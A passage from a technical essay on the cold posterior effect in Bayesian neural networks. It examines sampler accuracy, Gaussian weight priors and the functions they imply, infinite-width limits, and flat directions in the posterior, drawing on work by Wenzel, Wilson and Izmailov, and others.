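| CNN-LSTM | No | Yes | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% | 0.693 |
| CNN-LSTM | Yes | No | 49% | 0.99 | 74.5% | 0.579 |
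| CNN-LSTM | No | No | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% | 0.698 |

With both techniques, the samplers came close to the ideal values, and Wenzel and colleagues ruled out poor simulation "with reasonably high confidence". The ResNet results partly support this conclusion, since going from the worst simulation to the best raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, while the gap to SGD was four points.

The IMDB rows are less reassuring. The configurational temperature was almost exactly at its target in all four runs, including two in which the classifier did little better than chance. The kinetic temperature separated the good run from the bad ones, but it is computed from the momentum, which converges much faster than the weights. A sampler trapped near one peak of a posterior with several peaks could pass both checks.

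Soon after the preprint appeared, Yuling Yao raised a related objection in *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Yao could not tell whether the bad predictions came from Bayesian inference or from the Langevin sampler, and wanted to see several independent chains compared, which would test more directly whether the sampler had covered the posterior.

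Izmailov and colleagues later ran full HMC on a ResNet-20 at T = 1, providing a reference for such a comparison. HMC reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 87.5% for the type of sampler that Wenzel and colleagues had used. The two methods chose the same class for 91% of test images, while separate HMC chains agreed on 94%. The experiment used no augmentation, a smaller prior variance and fewer training images, so the two-point gap may not hold in Wenzel and colleagues' setup. But it shows that the sampler's predictions can differ from HMC's by enough to matter here.

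### Small networks, batch size and more samples

SG-MCMC also leaves out the accept-or-reject step that keeps HMC unbiased. To see whether this matters, Wenzel and colleagues compared the two samplers on the synthetic task mentioned earlier, which has 100 training points, five input features and three classes. Both samplers predicted best at T = 1. The symmetrised KL divergence between their predictions was around 0.00001 for networks with one hidden layer and around 0.001 for those with two or three.

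This was an easy test to pass. Both samplers used all 100 points at every step, so there was no minibatch noise. The test cross-entropies were roughly 1.07 to 1.11, and a uniform guess among three classes scores 1.10, so there was little to learn and the samplers' results had little room to differ. Yao still saw a discrepancy in the curves for the deeper networks. In his reading notes on the paper, Matt Graham accepts the result for this model but questions whether it extends to realistic networks and data. HMC also sampled inefficiently at low temperatures. Below T = 0.05, its 2,500 saved samples were worth as few as 189 independent ones in the deepest network.

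Wenzel and colleagues tested minibatch noise separately on the real tasks by repeating the ResNet experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and the IMDB experiment with batches of 16 to 128 reviews. The best temperature was below 1 every time. The smallest batch gave the best cross-entropy on both tasks, whereas larger batches should have helped if noisy gradients were spoiling the predictions. But even 256 images are only half a percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen with no gradient noise.

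Another possibility was that 27 networks are too few. Networks sampled at T = 1 disagree more than cold ones, so a small ensemble gives a noisier estimate of the true average. For an ensemble of size $S$, the expected test cross-entropy has the form

$$C(S) = C(\infty) + \frac{a_1}{S} + \frac{a_2}{S^2} + \cdots$$

Wenzel and colleagues fitted this curve to the measured scores and estimated 0.341 for an infinite ResNet ensemble at T = 1. That improves on 0.358 but is still worse than the cold ensembles. The estimate is for a longer run of the same sampler, so any bias in the sampler would also affect the infinite ensemble.

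They also tested whether sampling destroys an advantage that SGD gets from its starting point. They trained a ResNet with SGD, switched to SG-MCMC for 500 epochs, and then switched back. The final network matched the accuracy and cross-entropy of ordinary SGD, so SGD could recover from wherever sampling had moved the weights. The experiment leaves open whether the posterior assigns the right probability to the networks visited during sampling.

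### The likelihood gets less attention

Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the likelihood caused the effect, since SGD uses the same likelihood and predicts well. They still tested augmentation and batch normalisation by removing both from the ResNet. Accuracy was then 0.7 points higher at T = 0.0193 than at T = 1, but cross-entropy was practically equal, and they called the result "slightly inconclusive". *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that T = 1 was best in a run of the same sampler code without augmentation.

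Their stronger argument rested on IMDB, where the effect appeared even though the likelihood was clean from the start. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same kind of CNN-LSTM at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and found the best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1. They used a different sampler and a prior variance at least forty times smaller, so either change could explain the disagreement.

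### Evidence against the prior

After ruling out other explanations, Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior was the reason cold posteriors predicted better. Part of their evidence is that networks drawn from this prior tend to put nearly all images in the same few classes, as discussed in the next section. The rest comes from three experiments on trained networks.

In the simplest experiment, they trained the ResNet with prior variances of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best temperature was well below 1 for all five. They also tried a prior that sets each layer's variance according to its number of inputs, a common rule for initialising networks. This made the predictions worse overall, and temperatures below 1 still gave better predictions than T = 1.

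Graham suspects that cooling works mainly by narrowing the prior, and would have liked to see the prior and the likelihood tempered separately. The same runs include one such comparison. The ResNet predicted well with a prior variance of 1 at T = 0.001, which gives an effective prior variance of 0.001. It predicted poorly with a prior variance of 0.001 at T = 1, where the effective prior is the same but the likelihood is untempered. For this network, then, much of the benefit of cooling must come from the sharper likelihood.

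The second experiment varied the amount of data. The posterior energy contains one log-likelihood term per example but only one log-prior term, so a bad prior should do the most damage when the training set is small. Wenzel and colleagues compared sampling at T = 1 with SGD on the same energy, using subsets of each training set. On IMDB the sampled predictions got worse quickly as the data shrank, as expected from a bad prior. On CIFAR-10 the T = 1 ensemble got worse only gradually, while the cross-entropy of the SGD network rose steeply. Bayesian averaging is supposed to help in this way when data are scarce, so the CIFAR-10 result counts against the view that the prior is to blame. Wenzel and colleagues called the results inconclusive but thought that they "somewhat implicate the prior".

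In the third, they trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth from one to four layers at a width of 128 units, and the width from 32 to 256 units at a depth of three layers. Larger networks predicted best at lower temperatures. This would be expected if the prior's faults grow with the network, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The posterior of a larger network may be harder to sample accurately. Also, with unit-variance weights, doubling the width of a layer doubles the variance of the signal that reaches each unit in the next layer, so these experiments changed the scale of the functions under the prior as well as the network's capacity.

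Wenzel and colleagues concluded that SG-MCMC was accurate enough and that the field needed better priors, though they allowed that the prior might not be the only cause. Their measurements are solid evidence that cold ensembles predicted better in the two set-ups they tested, with this sampler and this prior. Their explanation is much weaker, because each test of the sampler either used a tiny network or could miss the failure that matters most, and the evidence on the prior conflicted between the two datasets.

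### An informative prior instead of a tuned temperature

In his post, Yao also questioned whether anyone should expect the exact posterior to predict best. In a simulated linear regression with 100 observations and 20 coefficients, he found that a variational approximation predicted new data better than the exact posterior, on average over many repetitions. The model had the correct form, and the sampler passed every check. The approximation was narrower than the exact posterior, much like a cold posterior.

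This result is consistent with the theorem that Bayes' rule predicts best on average over the prior. Yao gave the coefficients an $\mathcal{N}(0,2)$ prior. If the data came from the assumed model and the exact posterior still predicted worse on average, the true parameters cannot have been typical draws from that prior. A reader of the post raised the same problem with a related example, in which the prior was flat and so could not have generated any coefficients.

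In Yao's explanation, an overly narrow posterior acts as extra regularisation, which helps when the stated prior is too vague. He would rather put the regularising information in the prior, where people can interpret it, than tune a temperature.

Cooling the posterior and tightening the prior have different effects, though. In the earlier example with four observations of one number, cooling to T = 0.1 leaves the posterior mean at 0.8 and cuts the variance from 0.2 to 0.02. Keeping T = 1 and reducing the prior variance from 1 to 0.1 also cuts the posterior variance, to 0.07, but pulls the mean down to 4/14, or 0.29. If a network's average prediction is good but underconfident, a prior that shrinks the weights may therefore not help.

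Yao pointed out that cooling a Laplace prior only makes it narrower and cannot turn it into a horseshoe prior, which has more mass near zero and heavier tails. In regression, the horseshoe tends to predict better than the Laplace when one averages over the posterior, although the Laplace works well for point estimates. He suggested that regularisation that suits a single fitted network may therefore be wrong for a posterior average, and noted that researchers have chosen architectures and training tricks almost entirely by how well they work for single networks.

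Gelman added in a postscript that he sometimes sees problems where the posterior mode makes more sense than the full posterior, and that he had no general explanation of when this happens. He also pointed out that when a posterior has several peaks, the distribution a computer returns may not be the one the model defines.

One commenter thought the fixed prior scales were clearly the problem. In the 1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal had given the scales their own priors and learned them from the data, and the commenter objected that Wenzel and colleagues cited Neal but tested only fixed scales. The commenter said that using one scale for every layer works badly even in a network with a single hidden layer, and that nobody had yet shown that learned scales would fail in deep networks.

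## What a Gaussian prior on weights says about functions

People who build an image classifier rarely have an opinion about any single weight. They do know something about the function from images to labels, for instance that similar photographs usually belong to the same class and that no class makes up nearly the whole dataset. Whether $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is a sensible prior on the weights therefore depends on the functions it implies.

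We can look at these functions by sampling, without using any training labels. Drawing every weight from its prior and computing the network's output for every input of interest with those same weights gives one function. Repeating this with fresh weights gives more draws from the function-space prior, in which the probability of a set of functions is the total prior probability of the weight settings that produce them.

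### Unit-variance weights give enormous outputs

Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ ReLU units and no biases. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. One output of the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j \max(0, z_j), \qquad z_j = u_j^\top x,$$

and every weight in $u_j$ and $v_j$ has an independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior.

1. Each $z_j$ is a weighted sum of independent standard normal variables, so it is normal with mean zero and variance $\lVert x \rVert^2$.
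2. The ReLU keeps only the positive half of this symmetric distribution, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z_j)^2] = \lVert x \rVert^2/2$.
3. The weight $v_j$ is independent of $z_j$ and has mean zero and variance 1, so each term of the sum has mean zero and variance $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$.
4. The $H$ terms are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{H \lVert x \rVert^2}{2}.$$

With 1,000 hidden units and a squared input norm of 100, the output variance is 50,000 and the standard deviation is about 224. In a classifier, these outputs are the logits, and the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 316. With two classes, the softmax gives a class more than 99% probability once its logit exceeds the other by 4.6, so nearly every network drawn from the prior gives one class more than 99%. Each additional hidden layer of 1,000 units multiplies the variance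 by 500, so with three hidden layers the standard deviation reaches about 112,000.

Dividing the prior variance by the width of the preceding layer removes this growth. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) traces the rule to Radford Neal, who exempted the first layer because the number of inputs is fixed. He scaling, a popular rule for initialising ReLU networks, sets the variance of every layer's weights to 2 divided by the number of inputs to that layer. For an input with 100 components and a squared norm of 100, the three choices give:

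| Prior variance, hidden weights | Prior variance, output weights | Standard deviation of an output | Two-class draws with one class above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 224 | 99% |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 7.1 | 65% |
| 2/100 | 2/1,000 | 1.4 | 2% |

These three priors are more alike than they look in the table. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so a change in one layer's scale carries through to the network's output. Wilson and Izmailov use this fact to prove that, in a ReLU network without biases, the prior variances of the layers affect only the scale of the output. Changing those variances makes the functions drawn from the prior more or less confident, but doesn't change how each function ranks the classes for a given image.

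Biases also affect the functions a prior produces, as Wenzel and colleagues found when generating synthetic data for their sampler test. Small networks with unit-variance priors gave nearly every input the same label. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, the labels varied more but hardly depended on the inputs. This is probably because small weights shrink the signal at every layer, while the last layer's biases reach the output directly and are the same for every input. Wenzel and colleagues settled on He scaling for the weights and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the biases.

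### Infinitely wide networks are Gaussian processes

Neal also showed that a network with a properly scaled prior becomes a Gaussian process as the hidden layer grows. The output is a sum of $H$ independent terms, each with variance proportional to $1/H$, so it approaches a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. The same holds for any weighted combination of the outputs at several inputs, so these outputs are jointly normal in the limit. The argument requires the terms to have finite variance, but the weights need not be normal.

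For the ReLU network with hidden weights of variance 1 and output weights of variance $1/H$, the kernel (the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs) is

$$K(x,x') = \frac{\lVert x \rVert \lVert x' \rVert}{2\pi}\left[\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. Setting $x = x'$ gives $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$, in agreement with the derivation above. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extend Neal's result to networks with several hidden layers. The second paper adds that finite networks in actual use may be very close to the limit.

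The limit makes the function-space prior explicit and allows exact Bayesian inference for regression with Gaussian noise. However, Wilson and Izmailov point out that the Gaussian process's kernel is fixed in advance, whereas a finite network can learn from the data which images to treat as similar. A result about the Gaussian process may therefore not hold for a trained network of ordinary width.

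Adlam and colleagues used the infinite-width limit to look for a cold posterior effect without sampling any weights. They trained the Gaussian process of a ReLU-type network with two hidden layers on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a standard initialisation rule to scale the weights. Accuracy and log-likelihood on 10,000 test images were both better at temperatures below 1. The scaling keeps the output from exploding with width, so such growth cannot explain the result. Adlam and colleagues suspect that the prior implies too much label noise, and they see no reason why a good initialisation scheme should also be a good prior.

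### What rescaling leaves unchanged

He scaling keeps the size of the signal constant from layer to layer, but the correlation between the signals for two different inputs still changes. In a wide ReLU network without biases, a correlation of $\rho$ before a hidden layer becomes

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho\right]$$

after it, which follows from the kernel above. Two perpendicular inputs start with a correlation of 0. After one hidden layer it is 0.32, after two 0.49, after five 0.74 and after ten 0.87. The only value that the formula leaves unchanged is 1, so a random network of this kind approaches a constant function as it gets deeper, at least for inputs of equal length. Skip connections, with which a ResNet adds a block's input to its output, slow this down because they carry part of the signal past the ReLU.

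Other activation functions can have the opposite problem. With tanh units and large weights, a random network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so adding depth makes the outputs for similar images less alike.

Depth also affects the tails of the prior. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied the prior distribution of a single unit in a network with independent Gaussian weights. They proved that for a unit $U$ in layer $\ell$, the probability of a large value falls off roughly as

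$$P(|U| \ge u) \approx e^{-u^{2/\ell}/K},$$

where $K$ is a constant. The first layer has Gaussian tails, the second exponential ones, and every later layer heavier tails still. The theorem covers ReLU and other activations that grow linearly in at least one direction. It extends to convolutional networks with pooling, but not to bounded units such as tanh, whose outputs cannot be large. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) shows that for other weight priors, too, the tails of the units depend on those of the weights.

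The heavy tails arise because a unit is normally distributed only given the activations in the layer below. Those activations determine its variance and are themselves random. Each further layer multiplies in another random factor, so a few draws produce very large values. Vladimirova and colleagues illustrated this with a 100-layer network whose width shrank from 1,000 units to 10. In 100,000 draws from the prior, the distribution in the last layer was extremely flat.

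This seems to contradict the Gaussian limit, but width and depth pull in opposite directions. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For an output that follows $L$ hidden ReLU layers of width $H$, without biases, it is

$$3\left(1 + \frac{5}{H}\right)^{L}.$$

At a width of 1,000 and a depth of 19, this is 3.3, which is nearly normal. At a width of 10, it is 10.1 with only three hidden layers. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change these values. The heavy tails therefore make little difference to a typical draw when a network is much wider than it is deep.

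Convolutional networks lose something else in the limit. They apply the same small filter at every position of an image, and this weight sharing is a large part of their appeal. Vladimirova and colleagues credit the Gaussian process limit for such networks to Novak and colleagues (2019). Suppose the last layer has a separate, independent weight for every position, with no pooling beforehand. Let $h_p(x)$ be the activation of a typical channel at position $p$. Since the weights for different positions are independent and have mean zero, products from different positions average to zero, and the kernel is

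$$K(x,x') \propto \sum_p \mathbb{E}\left[h_p(x)\,h_p(x')\right].$$

Each expectation involves a single position, so it is the same whether the network uses one filter everywhere or a different filter at each position. At infinite width, an isotropic Gaussian prior on this architecture therefore gives the same prior over functions with or without weight sharing. This prior does not treat a cat on the left of an image as especially similar to the same cat on the right. Averaging the activations over positions before the last layer restores the missing terms, as does a prior that correlates neighbouring weights. Weight sharing still matters at finite width.

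### Draws that put every image in the same classes

Wenzel and colleagues sampled their image classifier in this way, drawing weights for a ResNet-20 from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and averaging each network's predicted probabilities over the whole CIFAR-10 training set. A network that divided the images evenly would give each class about 10%. In the draws they show, nearly all the probability went to the same few classes for every image. He scaling did not help, whether the biases had unit variance or were practically zero. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that this is a poor prior, because nobody would expect its typical functions to describe photographs.

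The average over 100 draws was close to uniform. Wilson and Izmailov, who repeated the experiment, call this average "completely reasonable", but it is little evidence for the prior. The last-layer weights for the ten classes have the same prior, so swapping two classes leaves the prior unchanged. The average over draws therefore has to be uniform for every image, however strange the individual functions are.

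High correlations between images explain much of the pattern. For a similar ResNet-20 under $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, Wilson and Izmailov report an average prior correlation of about 0.9 between the logits of different CIFAR-10 images. Even a linear model gave 0.82, so much of the similarity is already in the pixels. At a correlation of 0.9, one can think of each logit as a part shared by all images, with 90% of the variance, plus an image-specific part with the other 10%, so the shared part is typically three times as large. If the logits are jointly normal, two images get the same top class in 86% of prior draws of a two-class network.

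Wilson and Izmailov regard the lopsided draws as an artefact of too large an output scale, which the softmax exaggerates. When they reduced the prior standard deviation, individual draws spread their probability more evenly over the classes. This answers only part of the objection. In a bias-free ReLU network, a smaller scale moves every class probability towards 10% but doesn't change the top class of any image, so a draw can still have the same top class for most images.

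Their better argument is that data quickly correct the shared part. If an output has a total prior variance of 1, with 0.9 shared across images and 0.1 independent between them, observing the output at ten images cuts the shared variance from 0.9 to about 0.01. Wilson and Izmailov found something similar in a real network. They started from a prior with variance 10, under which each draw favoured one class, and sampled the posterior after 10, 100 and 1,000 training images. The class probabilities quickly became more balanced. Balanced probabilities do not guarantee correct predictions, but the experiment shows that a severe fault in prior draws can disappear after very few labels.

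### Random networks favour simple functions

The lopsided draws are only one feature of the prior. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a vague Gaussian prior becomes useful when combined with a good architecture. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* likewise argues that a vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network does not produce a vague prior over functions.

They tested this on handwritten digits with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They measured the correlation between the logits for pairs of images across 100 draws from the prior. At prior standard deviations of 0.02, 0.1 and 1, the correlation was higher for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. The network had seen no labels, so this similarity came from the architecture and the images. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2016), who raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier on CIFAR-10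 from 54% to 71% by first passing the images through an untrained convolutional network.

In another experiment, Wilson and Izmailov replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and estimated the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the prior gives to the observed labels. It fell as the labels became more random, so the prior gives real labels more probability than random ones. They used a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between weights. This method is crude, but the trend agrees with the digit experiment.

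A separate line of work counts functions directly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. Writing the 128 outputs in a row gives a string of bits, and a compression algorithm measures its complexity $K$. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found in 2018 that for random ReLU networks, the prior probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity:

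$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so almost all functions are complex. A prior that gives each function a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$ offsets this growth and makes every level of complexity about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random tanh networks with ten layers and found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at a weight scale of 1. At a scale of 8, in the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but there were so few of them that most draws were complex.

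They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. The training half is consistent with $2^{64}$ functions, and choosing among them uniformly does no better than guessing. On simple targets, the networks with scale 1 made far fewer test errors than those with scale 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. Results on image data were similar. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images generalised worse as the weight scale or the depth increased.

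Multiplying the measured prior by a likelihood also accurately predicted the complexities of the functions that ordinary training found from 1,000 random initialisations. This is strong evidence that the function-space prior matters for generalisation, but weaker evidence about Bayesian predictions at T = 1. The likelihood was 1 for a function that fits every training label and 0 for any other, whereas a softmax likelihood leaves some posterior probability on networks that get training labels wrong. The measured prior also covers only the predicted class for each input, so it contains no information about confidence.

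The draws of Wenzel and colleagues are consistent with simplicity bias. The simplest function gives every input the same label, so one would expect a prior that favours simple functions to produce many nearly constant ones. Whether such a prior is bad depends on how it ranks the functions that remain after the data rule out the constant ones.

### From a prior draw to a posterior

The confidence of prior draws is a poor guide to confidence after training. Marek and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from Gaussian priors of many scales and measured the average confidence on the CIFAR-10 training images. Small weights give logits near zero and a confidence of about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Large weights give confident predictions, and the prior scale determined prior confidence exactly. After training, however, the prior scale hardly affected confidence. A cold posterior could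 reach 99% even when draws from its prior had a confidence near 10%.

Gaussian process regression shows how data can override the scale while other features of the prior persist. Multiplying the kernel by a constant $c$ turns the posterior mean into

$$K(x_*, X)\left[K(X,X) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{c} I\right]^{-1} y.$$

The constant appears only next to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the scale hardly affects the mean when the noise is small. The correlations in $K$ still determine how the prediction at a new input weights each training label. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that the covariance between inputs matters more than the output scale, and that it still matters in large datasets. One can estimate this covariance by comparing the outputs for pairs of images over many prior draws.

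Samples from the prior cannot show much about the functions that receive most of the posterior probability. Guessing labels at random would match all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels with probability $10^{-50{,}000}$. Random networks may do far better than guessing, but no feasible number of draws would include one that fits the training set. Suppose two functions fit every label equally well, one with a prior probability of $10^{-1000}$ and the other of $10^{-1003}$. The posterior favours the first by 1,000 to 1, but neither would turn up in a sample from the prior.

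Prior draws are most relevant when labels are scarce. With a full training set, a direct test would compare accurate posteriors under different priors. Arbel and colleagues note that this is hard for neural networks because one can rarely recover the true posterior, so an apparent difference between two priors may come from how well the algorithm approximated each posterior. The lopsided ResNet-20 draws are thus a good reason to doubt that $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ describes anyone's beliefs about photographs, but they do not establish that this prior causes the poor predictions at T = 1.

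## How the prior acts on weights the data cannot fix

The classical argument that the prior matters less and less as data accumulate rests on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under its conditions, the posterior after $n$ observations approaches a normal distribution around the true parameters, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, for any smooth prior that gives those parameters positive density. Neural networks violate the condition that the data must provide information about every direction in parameter space. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, points out that their posterior can narrow to a single function and still keep the prior's spread along directions in parameter space that leave the function unchanged.

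In the earlier example of two weights, the data constrain only their sum, so their difference keeps its prior variance of 2 however many data points one collects.

### Flat directions in a linearised network

To find such directions in a real network, start from a trained solution $w^*$ and replace the network by its linear approximation there:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, w^*) + J(x)\,(w - w^*).$$

The matrix $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Let $J$ stack these matrices for all training inputs, and let the prior be $\mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$. The posterior is then approximately normal, with the precision matrix (inverse covariance)

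$$J^\top \Lambda J + \frac{1}{s^2} I,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Now take a direction $v$ with $Jv = 0$. Moving the weights along $v$ leaves every training output unchanged, and multiplying the precision matrix by $v$ gives just $v/s^2$. The posterior variance along $v$ is therefore $s^2$, the same as under the prior.

A cold posterior multiplies the whole precision matrix by $1/T$, so the variance along $v$ becomes $Ts^2$. Tempering only the likelihood multiplies just the likelihood term by $1/T$, so the variance along $v$ stays at $s^2$ at every temperature.

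In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) split the covariance this way and note that all the probability along such directions comes from the prior. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) prove that in linear models with $k$ weights and $n < k$ observations, $k - n$ directions keep exactly their prior variance.

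Counting weights is not always enough to guarantee flat directions. The ResNet that Roy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights, more than the 50,000 training images. But each image has ten outputs, which gives up to 500,000 constraints. Flat directions can still come from symmetries of the network, and many other directions are nearly flat. If the data contribute curvature $\lambda$ along a direction, the posterior variance there is

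$$\frac{s^2}{1 + \lambda s^2}.$$

At $\lambda s^2 = 100$ the posterior variance is 1% of the prior variance, and at $\lambda s^2 = 0.01$ it is 99%. The loss has little curvature when a classifier is confident. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but 0.01 at 99%. A network that fits its training labels confidently can therefore have many nearly flat directions even when it has fewer weights than constraints.

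### How the spread reaches new inputs

Flat directions do not affect the linearised network's training outputs, but they can affect its outputs elsewhere. Let $P$ be the projection onto the flat directions. For a single output at a new input $x_*$, they add a variance of

$$T s^2\, \lVert P\, J(x_*)^\top \rVert^2$$

under the cold posterior. Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and every training input has $x_2 = 0$. The data contain no information about $w_2$, so under an $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior its posterior is also $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. For a new input with $x_2 = 3$, this adds a variance of 9 at T = 1, or 0.09 in a cold posterior at T = 0.01. The MAP estimate sets $w_2$ to zero and ignores $x_2$.

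In this linear model the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, but a ReLU unit makes them differ. If its input is $3w_2$, its average output is about 1.2, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. So the spread of a weight that the data do not constrain can shift the average prediction as well as widen the range of predictions.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found this problem in handwritten digits, whose border pixels are black in every training image. When they sampled a fully connected network with HMC, the first-layer weights for those pixels looked like draws from the prior, whereas the MAP weights were near zero. They proved that the same thing happens whenever the inputs have an exact linear dependence, and that a corresponding problem occurs in convolutional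 layers with small image patches. For a ResNet-20 on the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had 44% accuracy and the MAP solution had 69%.

But on clean test images, the same Bayesian average beat the MAP solution by more than five percentage points. It did worse on inputs that broke regularities of the training set, which ordinary test images rarely do. Cooling to T = 0.01 helped smaller networks with some kinds of added noise, but it lowered accuracy on some other corruptions of the digits and barely improved average accuracy.

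Moving the weights along many flat directions doesn't change predictions on new inputs either. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. When they moved the weights by about half the length of the weight vector, in a random combination of the 500 flattest directions, the classifier labelled every point as before. A step about a hundredth as long, along the three directions with the most curvature, changed the decision boundary substantially.

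### A typical draw is far from the MAP estimate

Even a modest spread in each flat direction adds up to a large total distance across many flat directions. In the earlier example of a million independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ weights, the squared length has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation about 1,400, so the length is about 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Cooling the prior to T = 0.01 divides each weight's standard deviation by ten, so nearly every draw has a length close to 100.

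The density at zero is $e^{500{,}000}$ times the density at length 1,000, but a thin shell of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{999{,}999}$. Short lengths have so little volume that they contain almost none of the probability.

The gap between the MAP estimate and a posterior draw remains if the data leave the likelihood flat in most directions. Suppose the data tightly fix 50,000 of the million directions. The MAP estimate of the linearised network is zero along the other 950,000, because only the weight penalty acts on them. A posterior draw is about $\sqrt{950{,}000} \approx 975$ away from the MAP estimate at T = 1, and 97 away in a cold posterior at T = 0.01. Tempering only the likelihood leaves the distance at 975.

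The linear approximation becomes less accurate over such distances. In a real network, the set of weights with the same training outputs is usually curved, so a long straight step along a flat direction leaves it. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior of a 44,000-weight network trained on handwritten digits. Weights sampled from the Gaussian gave 92.6% accuracy in the linearised network but 14.6% in the original. The exact posterior avoids this failure because it follows the curved set.

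The ResNet-20 runs of Wenzel and colleagues suggest that the spread along flat directions is not the main reason T = 1 predicted badly in their experiments. The cold posterior predicted well and the T = 1 posterior with the same effective prior variance did not, although both have the same spread along flat directions. The benefit of cooling this ResNet must therefore come largely from directions that the data constrain, though extra flat directions may contribute to the colder optimal temperatures of larger networks.

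### Symmetries that the Gaussian prior keeps or breaks

Some changes to the weights leave a network's output the same for every input, not just the training inputs. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, studied how an isotropic Gaussian prior behaves under three such symmetries:

- Rescaling: multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number.
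- Sign flips: reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. This works for linear and tanh units but not for ReLU.
- Permutation: swap two units in a layer along with their connections. A layer of 16 units has $16!$ orderings, or about 20 trillion.

Sign flips and permutations do not change the density of an isotropic Gaussian, so every solution has copies with equal posterior density. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows this in a network with two hidden units, where permutation duplicates the posterior's main peak.

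Rescaling changes the density under a Gaussian prior. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, but their squared lengths are 2 and about 100. With unit prior variance, the first pair has about $e^{49}$ times the density of the second. The Gaussian prior therefore favours solutions in which the weights into and out of a unit have similar sizes. A prior that rescaling left unchanged would have an infinite integral, and researchers rarely use one.

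### One slope, many weights

The main example of Kobialka and colleagues is a linear network with one input, $M$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = \left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m\right) x.$$

The model has $2M$ weights, but its output depends only on the slope $\sum_m a_m b_m$. If the data fix the slope at $\beta$, the posterior is the prior restricted to weights whose products sum to $\beta$. Flipping the signs of $a_m$ and $b_m$ together leaves the posterior unchanged, so every weight has mean zero. The units are interchangeable, so each pair contributes equally to the slope on average, and the covariance between $a_m$ and $b_m$ is $\beta/M$.

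As $M$ grows, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance $s^2$. For $\beta = 0$, restricting the sum lowers the expected squared length of all the weights from $2Ms^2$ to $(2M-2)s^2$, so each weight has variance $s^2(1 - 1/M)$. Kobialka and colleagues give a smaller correction, of order $1/M^2$, but the same limit. In their plots, the joint posterior of $a_m$ and $b_m$ has a butterfly shape for one hidden unit and becomes nearly round as they add hidden units. They call this growing resemblance to the prior "prior conformity".

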